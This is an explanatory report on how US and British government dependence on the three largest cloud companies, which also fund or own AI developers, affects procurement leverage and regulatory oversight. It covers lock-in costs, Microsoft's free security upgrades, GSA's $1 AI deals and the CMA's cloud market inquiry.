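# Government dependence on large cloud companies and the oversight of AI

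## How governments came to depend on three cloud companies that also back AI developers

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software from a supplier's data centres over a network. Government departments use it for work such as email, payroll, case files and maps, and many of them rent from the same three American firms: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Analysts call these firms hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Their parent companies also own, fund or host leading AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models.

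A government that regulates one of these companies is therefore often its customer too. As a large buyer, it can insist on terms for AI in its contracts (procurement conditions). But if it cannot easily leave, it has less bargaining power and may hesitate to fine or restrict the company that runs its systems.

### What a cloud is, and why agencies moved to one

The usual definition of cloud computing, from the US standards agency NIST, is a shared pool of computing resources that customers can call up on demand and release with little effort or contact with the supplier (quoted in Ramzanali, 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper). Amazon launched the modern form of the business in 2006, followed by Google in 2008 and Microsoft in 2010.

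Suppliers sell cloud services in three layers. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consists of servers, storage and networks on which the customer installs and runs its own software. In the platform layer above it, the supplier also runs the databases and programming tools, and the customer writes only its own programs. The top layer is the finished application, such as email or a word processor, which staff open in a browser. Ramzanali notes that the line between the lower two layers has long been blurry, and market figures often combine them.

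How hard it is to switch suppliers depends on the layer. A plain rented server is much the same everywhere, so moving its contents to a rival's machine takes modest work, but a program written for one supplier's database service may need rewriting before it runs anywhere else. Agencies mostly get AI models through the platform layer, as a service that their own programs send text to and receive answers from, or inside an application that staff already use.

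Agencies moved to the cloud because, according to Ramzanali, it usually costs less than running their own servers and adapts faster. Without it, a tax office that needs ten times its normal capacity in filing week would have to own machines that stand idle for most of the year. In its 2011 Federal Cloud Computing Strategy, the White House told US agencies to consider cloud services first and estimated that $20 billion of the roughly $80 billion they spent each year on information technology could move to the cloud. Britain adopted a "Cloud First" rule for central government in 2013.

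Government dependence on cloud companies extends well into daily administration. Ramzanali gives the example of the US Postal Service, which runs hundreds of operational tasks on cloud services, in a later essay, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology. This dependence exposes customers to their suppliers' mistakes. Human error took parts of AWS and Azure offline in late October 2025, and bank customers lost access to their accounts during the AWS outage. Earlier cloud failures had grounded flights and halted government services.

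### How much of the market the three companies hold

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS received 26% of worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) takes these figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, who estimated the whole market at $168 billion for the quarter. Oracle and Alibaba came next with 4% each.

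The three companies together hold about 61% of the cloud market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported their share as 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, so it has barely changed while the market has more than doubled. Their combined quarterly sales rose from about $67 billion to about $102 billion in a year. Google's share rose by three percentage points and Amazon's fell by three.

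Ramzanali compares the three largest cloud companies' 61% market share with concentration in other American industries. The three largest airlines have 63% of their market, the three largest fixed broadband providers 68%, and the three largest commercial banks 35%. He wants Congress to make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell off their cloud businesses, and he chose the comparison to show that lawmakers regulate equally concentrated industries far more closely. The 61% figure is a limited guide to government dependence because it covers all business customers worldwide and doesn't measure how hard it is to leave a provider. Google has only 16% of the market, but that doesn't make it easier for a ministry that has built everything on Google Cloud to switch.

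### Ownership, minority stakes and hosting contracts

The hyperscalers have three sorts of tie to AI developers, and each gives a different kind of control.

Ownership is the simplest way for a cloud company to back an AI developer. Google owns Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and designs the chips they run on. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, though both sell other developers' models too. When a government asks for a change in how Gemini handles the government's data, the same management oversees both the hosting of the data and the training of the model, so it can order the change.

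A hyperscaler with a minority stake owns part of a developer that makes its own decisions. Microsoft put its holding in OpenAI at roughly 27% when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and OpenAI has sold further shares since. All three hyperscalers have invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the terms became public when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the shareholdings that Anthropic expected after the listing. Anthropic then sold more shares, at a higher price, than those projections assumed, so the final percentages will be slightly different. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported in October that Amazon had listed $18 billion invested in Anthropic in its quarterly accounts.

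Amazon and Google have a claim on more than a quarter of Anthropic's value but almost no formal power over its decisions, although a stake of that size would normally bring a say in who runs the company. In the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that its business partners mainly hold "Class N" shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the board.

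The cloud companies may gain some influence through the conditions on their funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts attached to Anthropic's first filing. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how restrictive they are. Rijo also reported a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which does not match the 14.7% projection, though the two figures may count different shares. Google and Microsoft still bought more stock, and Anthropic (2026) announced that they were among seven companies that together bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing.

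The last tie is the hosting contract, under which a developer rents the machines that train and run its models. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, according to Sean's calculation from the amended prospectus (*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. OpenAI's largest promise to a hyperscaler is $250 billion to Azure, made in the 2025 reorganisation, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the investor news service AIStockWire.

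| Hyperscaler | AI developer | Ownership | Developer's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind | Full | None (same company) |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7%, non-voting, projected (EconoTimes) | At least $121.3 billion, 2026 to 2033 (Sean) |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%, non-voting, projected (EconoTimes) | At least $110.0 billion, 2026 to 2036 (Sean) |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Non-voting shares, percentage undisclosed | At least $44.9 billion, 2026 to 2033 (Sean) |
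| Microsoft | OpenAI | Minority stake, roughly 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion (AIStockWire) |

Hosting an AI developer gives a cloud company no vote in the developer's affairs, but the company can deliver computing capacity late and often controls a marketplace where the developer sells its products. Anthropic took about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the hyperscalers' online marketplaces, where the cloud company bills the customer, deducts a fee and passes on the rest. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the three companies as firms that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

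The cloud companies also depend on the AI developers they back. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Xbox brought in. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum spending makes up about 19% of the business that AWS has under contract but has yet to deliver.

These differences determine which company a government has to persuade. If it threatens to take its cloud business away from Google, it puts pressure on the owner of Gemini. The same threat may hurt Amazon, but Amazon cannot make Anthropic change its acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude. Because Amazon and Anthropic are separate companies, an agency unhappy with Claude can drop it and keep its cloud provider, and an agency that wants to leave Amazon can still get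 Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

### What makes a cloud hard to leave

Lock-in occurs when switching providers would take so much money or time, or carry so much risk, that a customer stays even on worse terms. The exit cost is the total money, time and risk of moving, and several factors contribute to it.

The barrier to switching that regulators mention most is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a cloud. Ramzanali counts it among the practices that make switching artificially expensive, and wants a law requiring free transfers. It may be one of the smaller costs for a customer that leaves altogether, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all waived it for departing customers in early 2024. The fee matters more to a customer that wants to split its work between two clouds, because data has to move between them every day.

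Proprietary services probably make it harder to switch suppliers than data transfer fees do. Each hyperscaler sells hundreds of products, many of them similar to its rivals' but with different programming languages, technical interfaces and tools. An agency that builds its software on one supplier's own database, identity system and AI tools has to rewrite the code that depends on them before it can leave. Large collections of data also take a long time to move, whatever the fee.

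Staff skills also make it harder for a government to change cloud suppliers. Its engineers train and qualify on one supplier's system, and its security teams know that system's settings and typical failures. To switch, the government must retrain them or compete with private firms to hire new people, and meanwhile run both systems with staff who know only one of them well.

Software licences tie a government's choice of cloud provider to the software it already uses. Microsoft sells the office programs and server software that most administrations use, and a company in that position can make its software more expensive or harder to run on a rival's cloud. An agency that moves its servers to the rival then faces those extra costs or difficulties, even if the rival's servers are cheaper.

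Finally, suppliers offer committed-spend discounts, lowering their prices if the customer promises to spend a certain amount over several years. The deals are private, so one agency cannot easily tell what another pays. They also discourage a gradual move, since every workload that goes to a rival brings the customer closer to missing its target. The discount saves the agency money, but the commitment weakens its bargaining position when it later wants something the supplier is reluctant to give.

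### The CLOUD Act

Governments outside the United States also worry about American law. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 grew out of a court case in which Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever the data are stored. Prosecutors still need a warrant, a subpoena or a court order, and the Act gives them no general right to search a cloud. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand that concerns a foreigner living abroad and would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, such as Britain or Australia. However, a German or French ministry's data in Frankfurt or Paris remain within reach of American prosecutors as long as an American company controls them. Encryption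 protects data better than location does if only the ministry holds the keys, because the Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data it cannot read. The Act covers only access to data, so an order to stop serving a customer would rest on other powers, such as sanctions. A government considering a sovereign cloud, a service sold as safe from foreign reach, therefore needs to check separately where the data are, who operates the machines and who owns the company.

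### When a threat to leave works

A government that wants a concession on AI from its cloud supplier can threaten to take its business elsewhere. The threat is credible only if leaving would cost the government less than the concession is worth to it, since otherwise the government would harm itself by carrying it out. Even then, the supplier will give way only if the business it would lose is worth more to it than the concession would cost.

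In a hypothetical example, a ministry pays a supplier $50 million a year and has four years left on its contract. The supplier keeps 30% of that as profit, so it would lose $60 million in profit if the ministry left. The ministry wants the right to test each new version of an AI model before the supplier switches it on. It values that right at $40 million over the four years, and granting it would cost the supplier $25 million. A rival offers the same service at the same price with the right included. The cost of moving to the rival depends on how the ministry built its systems.

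| Invented exit costs, $ million | Mostly standard services | Mostly proprietary services |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | 1 | 1 |
| Rewriting software | 8 | 45 |
| Retraining staff | 3 | 9 |
| Running two systems during the move | 18 | 35 |
| Total exit cost | 30 | 90 |

With standard services, leaving would cost the ministry $30 million and gain it something worth $40 million, so it would be $10 million better off. The supplier can work this out, so it grants the right at a cost of $25 million rather than lose $60 million, and the ministry does not have to move.

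With proprietary services, the ministry would have to spend $90 million on leaving to gain a right worth $40 million. The supplier knows the ministry will stay, so it refuses to grant the right. The ministry wants the right as much as before, and the supplier could still afford to grant it, so the exit cost alone explains the different result. The result changes when the exit cost passes $40 million, the value of the right to the ministry. The egress fee makes little difference in either case.

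A ministry with a low exit cost may still fail to win the right it wants. If the supplier expects ten other customers of the same size to demand the same right, the concession costs it $275 million, and the supplier will let the ministry leave. A government that buys for all its agencies together is in a stronger position than a single agency because it puts more of the supplier's profit at stake. In practice, each side also has to guess at the other's figures, and the supplier may well guess better because it can see which of its services the ministry uses.

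Regulation is different because a government can pass a law without threatening to leave its supplier. Dependence then matters because of what the supplier might do in return, or what officials fear it might do. If the supplier of the ministry with the $90 million exit cost threatened to withdraw unless the government dropped a testing rule, the ministry would rather lose the rule, worth $40 million, than pay $90 million to replace the service. But the supplier would be giving up $60 million in profit to avoid a cost of $25 million, so the threat is hard to believe. The threat is more serious if the rule would cost the supplier more than it earns from the whole market. It is most serious when the supplier's own government orders the service to stop, because the decision then no longer depends on the supplier's profit.

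For the same reason, a government's failure to win a concession does not by itself show that it was unable to leave its cloud provider. It may instead have valued the concession little and not pressed for it. Telling these cases apart requires some evidence of what the government asked for and what it believed switching providers would cost.

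## Free and discounted offers to US federal agencies

A supplier can make it harder for a customer to leave by giving something away. Microsoft did this in 2021, when it offered US federal agencies better security software free for a limited time. In 2025 the government accepted similar offers for AI products, the first of which expired in autumn 2026.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In August 2021 President Joe Biden called the heads of the largest technology companies to the White House after a series of cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran. He asked them for firm commitments to help protect the government's systems, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. In 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported on what came of the pledge, drawing on accounts from eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer,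 most of whom spoke anonymously.

Many federal employees used Microsoft software under the G3 licence, which lacked the company's advanced security tools. Those came only with the G5 licence, whose retail price is nearly 60% higher. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from agencies including the National Nuclear Security Administration. The G5 tools might have alerted agencies to the break-in, and some members of Congress afterwards accused Microsoft of charging extra for basic security.

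The White House wanted Microsoft to permanently add the advanced tools to the licences that agencies already held. Microsoft refused, and instead offered the G5 security features free for up to a year, along with free consultants to install them. Senator Ron Wyden had urged the government to reconsider its dependence on Microsoft before giving it more contracts, but the administration doesn't appear to have used this as a threat. Microsoft would have had little reason to believe such a threat, because millions of government employees worked in Windows, Word and Outlook.

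The trial became a long-term purchase in four steps:

1. Consultants installed the software. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered agencies a single security tool free for a year, and fewer took it up than the company had hoped. This time its consultants worked inside the agencies, set up the products and trained the staff.
2. Agencies dropped competing products. Microsoft's salespeople told them that the security software they had bought elsewhere was now redundant. One upgrade could displace half a dozen suppliers, according to Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesman who now works for a competitor.
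3. The free period ended. Each agency then had to start paying for G5 or remove software its staff had learned to use and replace the products it had dropped.
4. Agencies bought more of Microsoft's cloud. The upgrades led customers towards other products that run on Azure, which charges by use, and the sales teams expected Azure to take business from Amazon as a result.

A hypothetical example shows why an agency that had refused G5 for years might keep it after a free trial. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for G3 and $3 million for other companies' security products, which it thinks are as good as Microsoft's. G5 costs $16 million a year, or $3 million more for what the agency considers the same protection, so it refuses. During the free year it drops the other products and pays only $10 million. At renewal, going back to the old arrangement would still save $3 million a year,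 but reinstalling the other products, retraining staff and running both sets of software during the change would cost a one-off $12 million. Over a three-year contract the agency would spend $12 million to save $9 million, so it stays with G5. Microsoft gives up $6 million in the free year and earns an extra $6 million in each of the next three.

According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, moved to G5 and began paying for it at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did the same. The 60% difference in retail price is a rough guide to how much more they paid, because large customers usually negotiate discounts.

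Microsoft told ProPublica that its "sole goal" had been to meet an urgent request from the administration. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, said that Microsoft had no guarantee of sales after the free period, that agencies could use other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because the products performed well. The Pentagon said it had tested products from several suppliers. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, denied any favouritism and said the department went ahead because it knew Microsoft's products worked.

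The renewals don't show who is right, because an agency would renew whether it was satisfied or couldn't afford to leave. Three people in sales said that a vice-president had asked for forecasts of which free users would become paying ones. This is good evidence that Microsoft planned for some users to start paying, but not of why each customer did. Biden had also ordered agencies to strengthen their defences in May 2021, so many would probably have bought better security anyway, from Microsoft or another company. A comparison with agencies that turned the offer down would help, but the former employees described only those that accepted.

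### The legal questions about gifts

Federal law generally requires open competition for government purchases and bars gifts from contractors. For the consulting part of its offer, Microsoft signed written agreements stating that it would receive no payment, which allows the government to accept free services lawfully. It treated the G5 upgrades as a 100% discount on contracts that agencies already had.

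James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, told ProPublica that the free upgrades might have broken the rule against accepting anything of value from a company that wants government business. Officials usually apply that rule to meals and tickets, and Nagle knew of no case that had applied it to free products for a whole agency. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was more concerned about later contracts. She thought the free services let the government skip a competition and locked it in for future purchases.

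Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, thought Microsoft might have illegally excluded competitors by making its product hard to remove before they could bid. Microsoft first said that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, then Biden's adviser on competition policy, denied this. He had taken one informal call from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and told him the White House could not approve such things. Microsoft then corrected its statement and said it had never asked for formal approval, though it still maintains that the offer raised no antitrust concerns.

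### Oversight of Microsoft after the upgrades

If dependence weakens oversight, it should show in how the government handled Microsoft's later security failures. In summer 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. MeriTalk reported that they got into the accounts of several American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and CIO Dive reported that they stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

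In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts under the Department of Homeland Security, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and urged the company to publish a plan for reform (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*).

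Dependence on Microsoft did not stop officials from criticising it in public. The board even treated the company's central place in the country's computer systems as a reason to demand more of it. But the board could only make recommendations and had no power to fine a supplier or bar it from contracts. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees.

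Microsoft's federal business seems to have continued much as before. In May 2024 Wyden and Senator Eric Schmitt wrote to the Pentagon, objecting that it was increasing its reliance on Microsoft instead of using several suppliers. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, announced a new agreement with discounts on Microsoft 365, Azure and other services. GSA estimated possible savings of $3.1 billion in the first year. By then Microsoft had promised to put security above everything else, so officials could say that the criticism had worked. They may also have judged that replacing Microsoft would cost more than the remaining risk justified, which would be a sign of lock-in.

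Another failure came to light in July 2025, shortly before that agreement, when investigative reporters revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands for them but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using China-based engineers on these systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and the Pentagon later sent the company a letter of concern and called for an outside audit. The government got what it wanted quickly, probably because Microsoft could give the work to engineers in other countries at little cost. A customer that cannot leave may still win a concession if it costs the supplier little and refusing would be embarrassing.

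The best evidence that dependence weakened a safeguard comes from the government's security reviews of cloud services. Since 2011 a GSA programme called FedRAMP has checked whether cloud products are safe enough for federal use. Its staff spent five years reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government work, and had serious doubts about its security. ProPublica reported in 2026 that they approved it anyway, partly because they lacked the resources to continue. According to its fuller account, the reviewers also felt they had little choice, because agencies could use GCC High during the review and it had spread so widely by late 2024.

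FedRAMP was therefore deciding whether to permit a service that agencies already relied on, and a refusal would have forced them to move to another. The programme was also short of staff and relied on assessment firms that the cloud companies pay, so dependence was not the only cause. A former reviewer said that two such firms had recommended GCC High although they could not fully vet it. One of the firms denied this and the other did not respond. Microsoft told ProPublica that it stands by its products and the steps it took to meet the requirements. A better-funded programme might have finished the review before GCC High became so hard to remove.

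The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has gone further than the other bodies. In 2023 it asked for public comments on cloud companies' business practices, and a coalition backed by Google and Amazon complained to it about Microsoft. In late 2024 the press reported that the FTC was conducting a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software licensing, security and AI businesses. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the commission was questioning Microsoft's competitors. The FTC rarely comments on open investigations, so the exact stage of this one is unknown. In October 2026 American technology managers were still asking regulators to step in. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey in which they said they chose Azure mainly to avoid extra fees. The inquiry had evidently not ended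 the licensing practices they objected to. But it continued after a change of president, which counts against the idea that federal reliance on Microsoft protects the company from regulators.

### AI products for a dollar or less

In 2025 GSA began negotiating directly with software companies for the whole government under a programme called OneGov. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued in a webinar that agencies buying separately get different terms and lose leverage (quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026).

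AI developers competed to offer federal agencies their products for little or nothing. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency, and GSA (2025) announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude, with access for Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google charged 47 cents, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. Elon Musk's company xAI charged 42 cents, which GSA (2025) presented as the lowest price and the longest term so far. Microsoft offered a free year of Copilot, its AI assistant, but only to agencies with the G5 licence. Agencies that had moved to G5 through the free security upgrades therefore qualified for free Copilot as well.

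| Supplier | Product | Price | First term | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year, ended 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage charges for 27 months |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Up to one year, extended to 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage charges |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | One year, extended to 15 November 2026 | Same price until 28 February 2027 |
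| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free with G5 | Up to 12 months, for agencies joining by September 2026 | Further discounts promised |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | First term still running |

Some later reports give Anthropic's price as $1 per user, which would still be far below the market rate. GSA's announcements of these deals cover prices, training, technical support and security approvals, but they don't mention any right for the government to test new model versions or receive incident reports. If the contracts contain nothing more, the government bargained mainly over price when its position was strongest, before anyone depended on the products.

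*GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) sets out the objections that Ask Sage, a small competitor, raised to the deals in August 2025. Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, so an agency with 10,000 users would normally pay $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year. Ask Sage argued that a $1 first year with no clear price for later years would reduce competition afterwards, and that some of the products lacked required security approvals.

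Federal purchasing rules use the term "buying in" for the risk Ask Sage described, in which a company bids below its costs and expects to recover the loss through later contracts at inflated prices. Such bids are legal, but the rules tell contracting officers to guard against companies recovering their losses this way, for example by fixing prices for later years in advance. Nobody has ruled on whether GSA did enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts, dismissed the protest in December 2025. Its decision, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), treats the $1 offer as a change to an existing contract, which is outside GAO's remit. GAO also found that Ask Sage, which had not bid for that contract, had no standing to complain, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

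### The case for the deals

GSA's main argument for the offers is that they save money. GSA (2026) estimates that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, of which about $1.4 billion comes from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That works out at $400 per employee, or about $33 a month over a year, close to the top of the commercial price range that Ask Sage cited. GSA may therefore have counted the full commercial price of every licence as a saving. If so, the total overstates what taxpayers gained, because agencies would not have bought AI subscriptions for their entire staff at that price.

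The argument that the offers speed up adoption is stronger. In May 2026 a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. Not all of those people necessarily use the tools, but few agencies could have run trials on that scale through ordinary purchasing. Stanton says that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. Trials also help an agency learn which product suits its work, and agencies could compare products because several developers offered trials at once. Microsoft's 2021 security upgrades gave agencies no such choice of suppliers.

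Approved tools may also be safer than the unapproved ones staff might otherwise use. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An official product with federal security approval gives them less reason to paste government documents into a personal account. But this also weakens the government's position when the discount ends, because the supplier knows that withdrawing the official tool may push staff back to unapproved ones.

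Tillipman expects dependence on AI products to come more from people than from technology, because staff build up saved projects and habits and most would rather stay than switch. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. She advised agencies to secure terms before the promotions ended, because their leverage would not last until renewal.

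### When the first terms ended

The renewals of autumn 2026 only partly bear out that warning. OpenAI replaced its $1 price with usage-based charges at half the normal rate for 27 months from October. The agreement has no minimum order and includes GSA's own contract terms for AI. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's reseller had warned that customers would have to renew at a price per user, but Google extended its 47-cent offer twice, the second time to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

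Competition between suppliers seems to have survived the first year, since suppliers that had fully locked in their customers would have had little reason to keep offering such discounts. Without a minimum order, an agency can also shift work to a rival gradually without penalty, unlike a customer with a committed-spend discount. Google may also be waiting to charge for Gemini so that more employees have time to get used to it.

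Agencies now bear a different risk because they pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the bill rises with use. The analyst firm Gartner says these costs are hard to predict because suppliers do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, notes that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the spending. Even at half price, an agency whose use grows tenfold pays five times what its original use would have cost at the full rate. GSA also ended free access to USAi, its own AI platform for federal staff, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

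Microsoft's free Copilot year is harder to judge, because agencies that joined in September 2026 may not have to pay until well into 2027. The company has already prepared a more expensive product for federal customers, its new top suite, G7. *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* (Foley, 2026) reported that Microsoft would start selling it to them the day after sign-up for the free offers closed.

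The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) came closest to admitting that it could not easily switch. It had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer. In October 2026, with that offer about to expire, it announced that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. The department said only Claude could meet its needs, because it needed to continue the Claude service it already had (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Those needs included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Tillipman pointed out that these are fairly general chatbot functions, and said HHS appeared to admit dependence in the notice.

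Earlier in 2026, however, another part of the department, the Food and Drug Administration, began switching its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An agency that runs its own chatbot can probably change the underlying model without much retraining, whereas employees who use Claude directly would have to rebuild their projects and habits. HHS gave no figure for the cost of switching in the reasoning Alder reported, so its notice could reflect lock-in or a wish to avoid a few months of trouble. The department plans to hold a competition and choose several suppliers. Its staff's use of Claude once rivals are available at similar prices will be better evidence of lock-in than the notice.

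## Britain: a large customer investigating its suppliers

British public bodies depend on the same cloud companies as US federal agencies do. The FTC has published no findings from its investigation of Microsoft, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed a full inquiry into the cloud market in 2025. It concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and that their customers struggled to leave. In 2026 it accepted promises from both companies instead of starting the process that could have led to binding rules for their clouds.

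### What the spending figures count

For *This rise of the splinternet?*, the trade magazine Computer Weekly analysed data from Tussell, a company that tracks public procurement. The analysis found that 95% of British public bodies bought hyperscale cloud in the financial year 2023/24, and that £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that public bodies paid to the largest technology suppliers that year went to hyperscalers or their resellers. Press coverage of British dependence usually relies on these two figures.

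Tussell's data cover the 150 technology suppliers that earn the most from the public sector, and more than 1,100 customers, including departments, councils, police forces and NHS organisations. AWS is the only one of the three hyperscalers on the list under its own name. Most cloud services reach public bodies through about 30 resellers, such as Softcat, Bytes and Capgemini. Computer Weekly identified these firms from their published accreditations and appears to have counted everything public bodies paid them, although many also sell consultancy. It also treated Oracle and IBM as hyperscalers.

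The £9.9 billion is therefore money paid to companies that sell hyperscale cloud, and spending on cloud itself must be much lower. The CMA estimates that British customers, public and private, spent £10.5 billion on cloud infrastructure and platforms in 2024. If the whole £9.9 billion had bought such services, the public sector would have made up about 94% of the market, leaving almost nothing for private customers. The government's own estimate of cloud spending, which officials cite in the blog post *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), is more than £1 billion a year, just over a tenth of the £9.9 billion. That estimate may be too low if it misses cloud services that departments buy inside larger outsourcing contracts.

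The 95% figure shows how widely public bodies use these clouds but not how much they rely on them, because a council with one small service counts the same as a department that runs everything there. HM Treasury no longer has its own servers, and about 60% of public-sector systems run in the cloud, according to City AM's *Treasury invests £63m in cloud services amid public sector overhaul*. These facts indicate dependence better than spending does, because they show how much a government would have to move.

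### Bulk-purchase agreements with each company

Departments buy much of their cloud services through framework contracts, under which the Crown Commercial Service, the central purchasing agency, approves suppliers and terms in advance. The agency also signed a memorandum of understanding with each hyperscaler that sets discounts as though the public sector were one customer. Every department, council and hospital still signs its own contract and decides how much to buy.

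Amazon's memorandum, the One Government Value Agreement, dates from 2020 and was renewed in 2023. It lowers AWS prices for bodies that commit to spending in advance. Microsoft has had similar agreements since 2018. The latest runs for five years from November 2024 and covers Microsoft 365, Azure and the Copilot AI assistant. Press reports in 2025 put the expected spending at about £9 billion. Google agreed discounts in 2020. In July 2025 it and the government announced a wider partnership, which includes training up to 100,000 civil servants. Ministers presented the partnership as a way to escape expensive contracts with older suppliers.

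The British agreements get public bodies a joint discount, but no single official can threaten to move all their contracts to a rival, so buying together strengthens the government's position less than it should. The government is also short of negotiators. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) puts public spending on technology at £14 billion a year or more, and the number of Crown Commercial Service staff who specialise in buying it at 120. In 2024 the press reported on an internal paper in which the government's technology unit warned that lock-in was weakening the government's position with cloud companies. This is the most direct sign that British officials thought dependence reduced their bargaining power, though the paper was about purchasing, not regulation.

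Government purchases also helped the American companies establish themselves in Britain. Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft, which had won only £6.4 million of business through the government's cloud catalogue since 2014, opened its first British data centre in September 2016 with the Ministry of Defence as an anchor tenant. Analysts said some departments had delayed their plans until the American data centres opened, while smaller British cloud firms were competing for the same work.

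### What the CMA found

Ofcom, the communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in 2022 and referred it to the CMA on 5 October 2023. A group of four independent members, chaired by Kip Meek, ran the inquiry and published its decision on 31 July 2025. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) gives these shares of the market in 2024, for Britain and the European Economic Area together:

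| Company | Infrastructure | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Campaigners often say that Amazon and Microsoft control 70–80% of the British market. That figure fits the upper part of the CMA's range for infrastructure but is far above its range for platforms.

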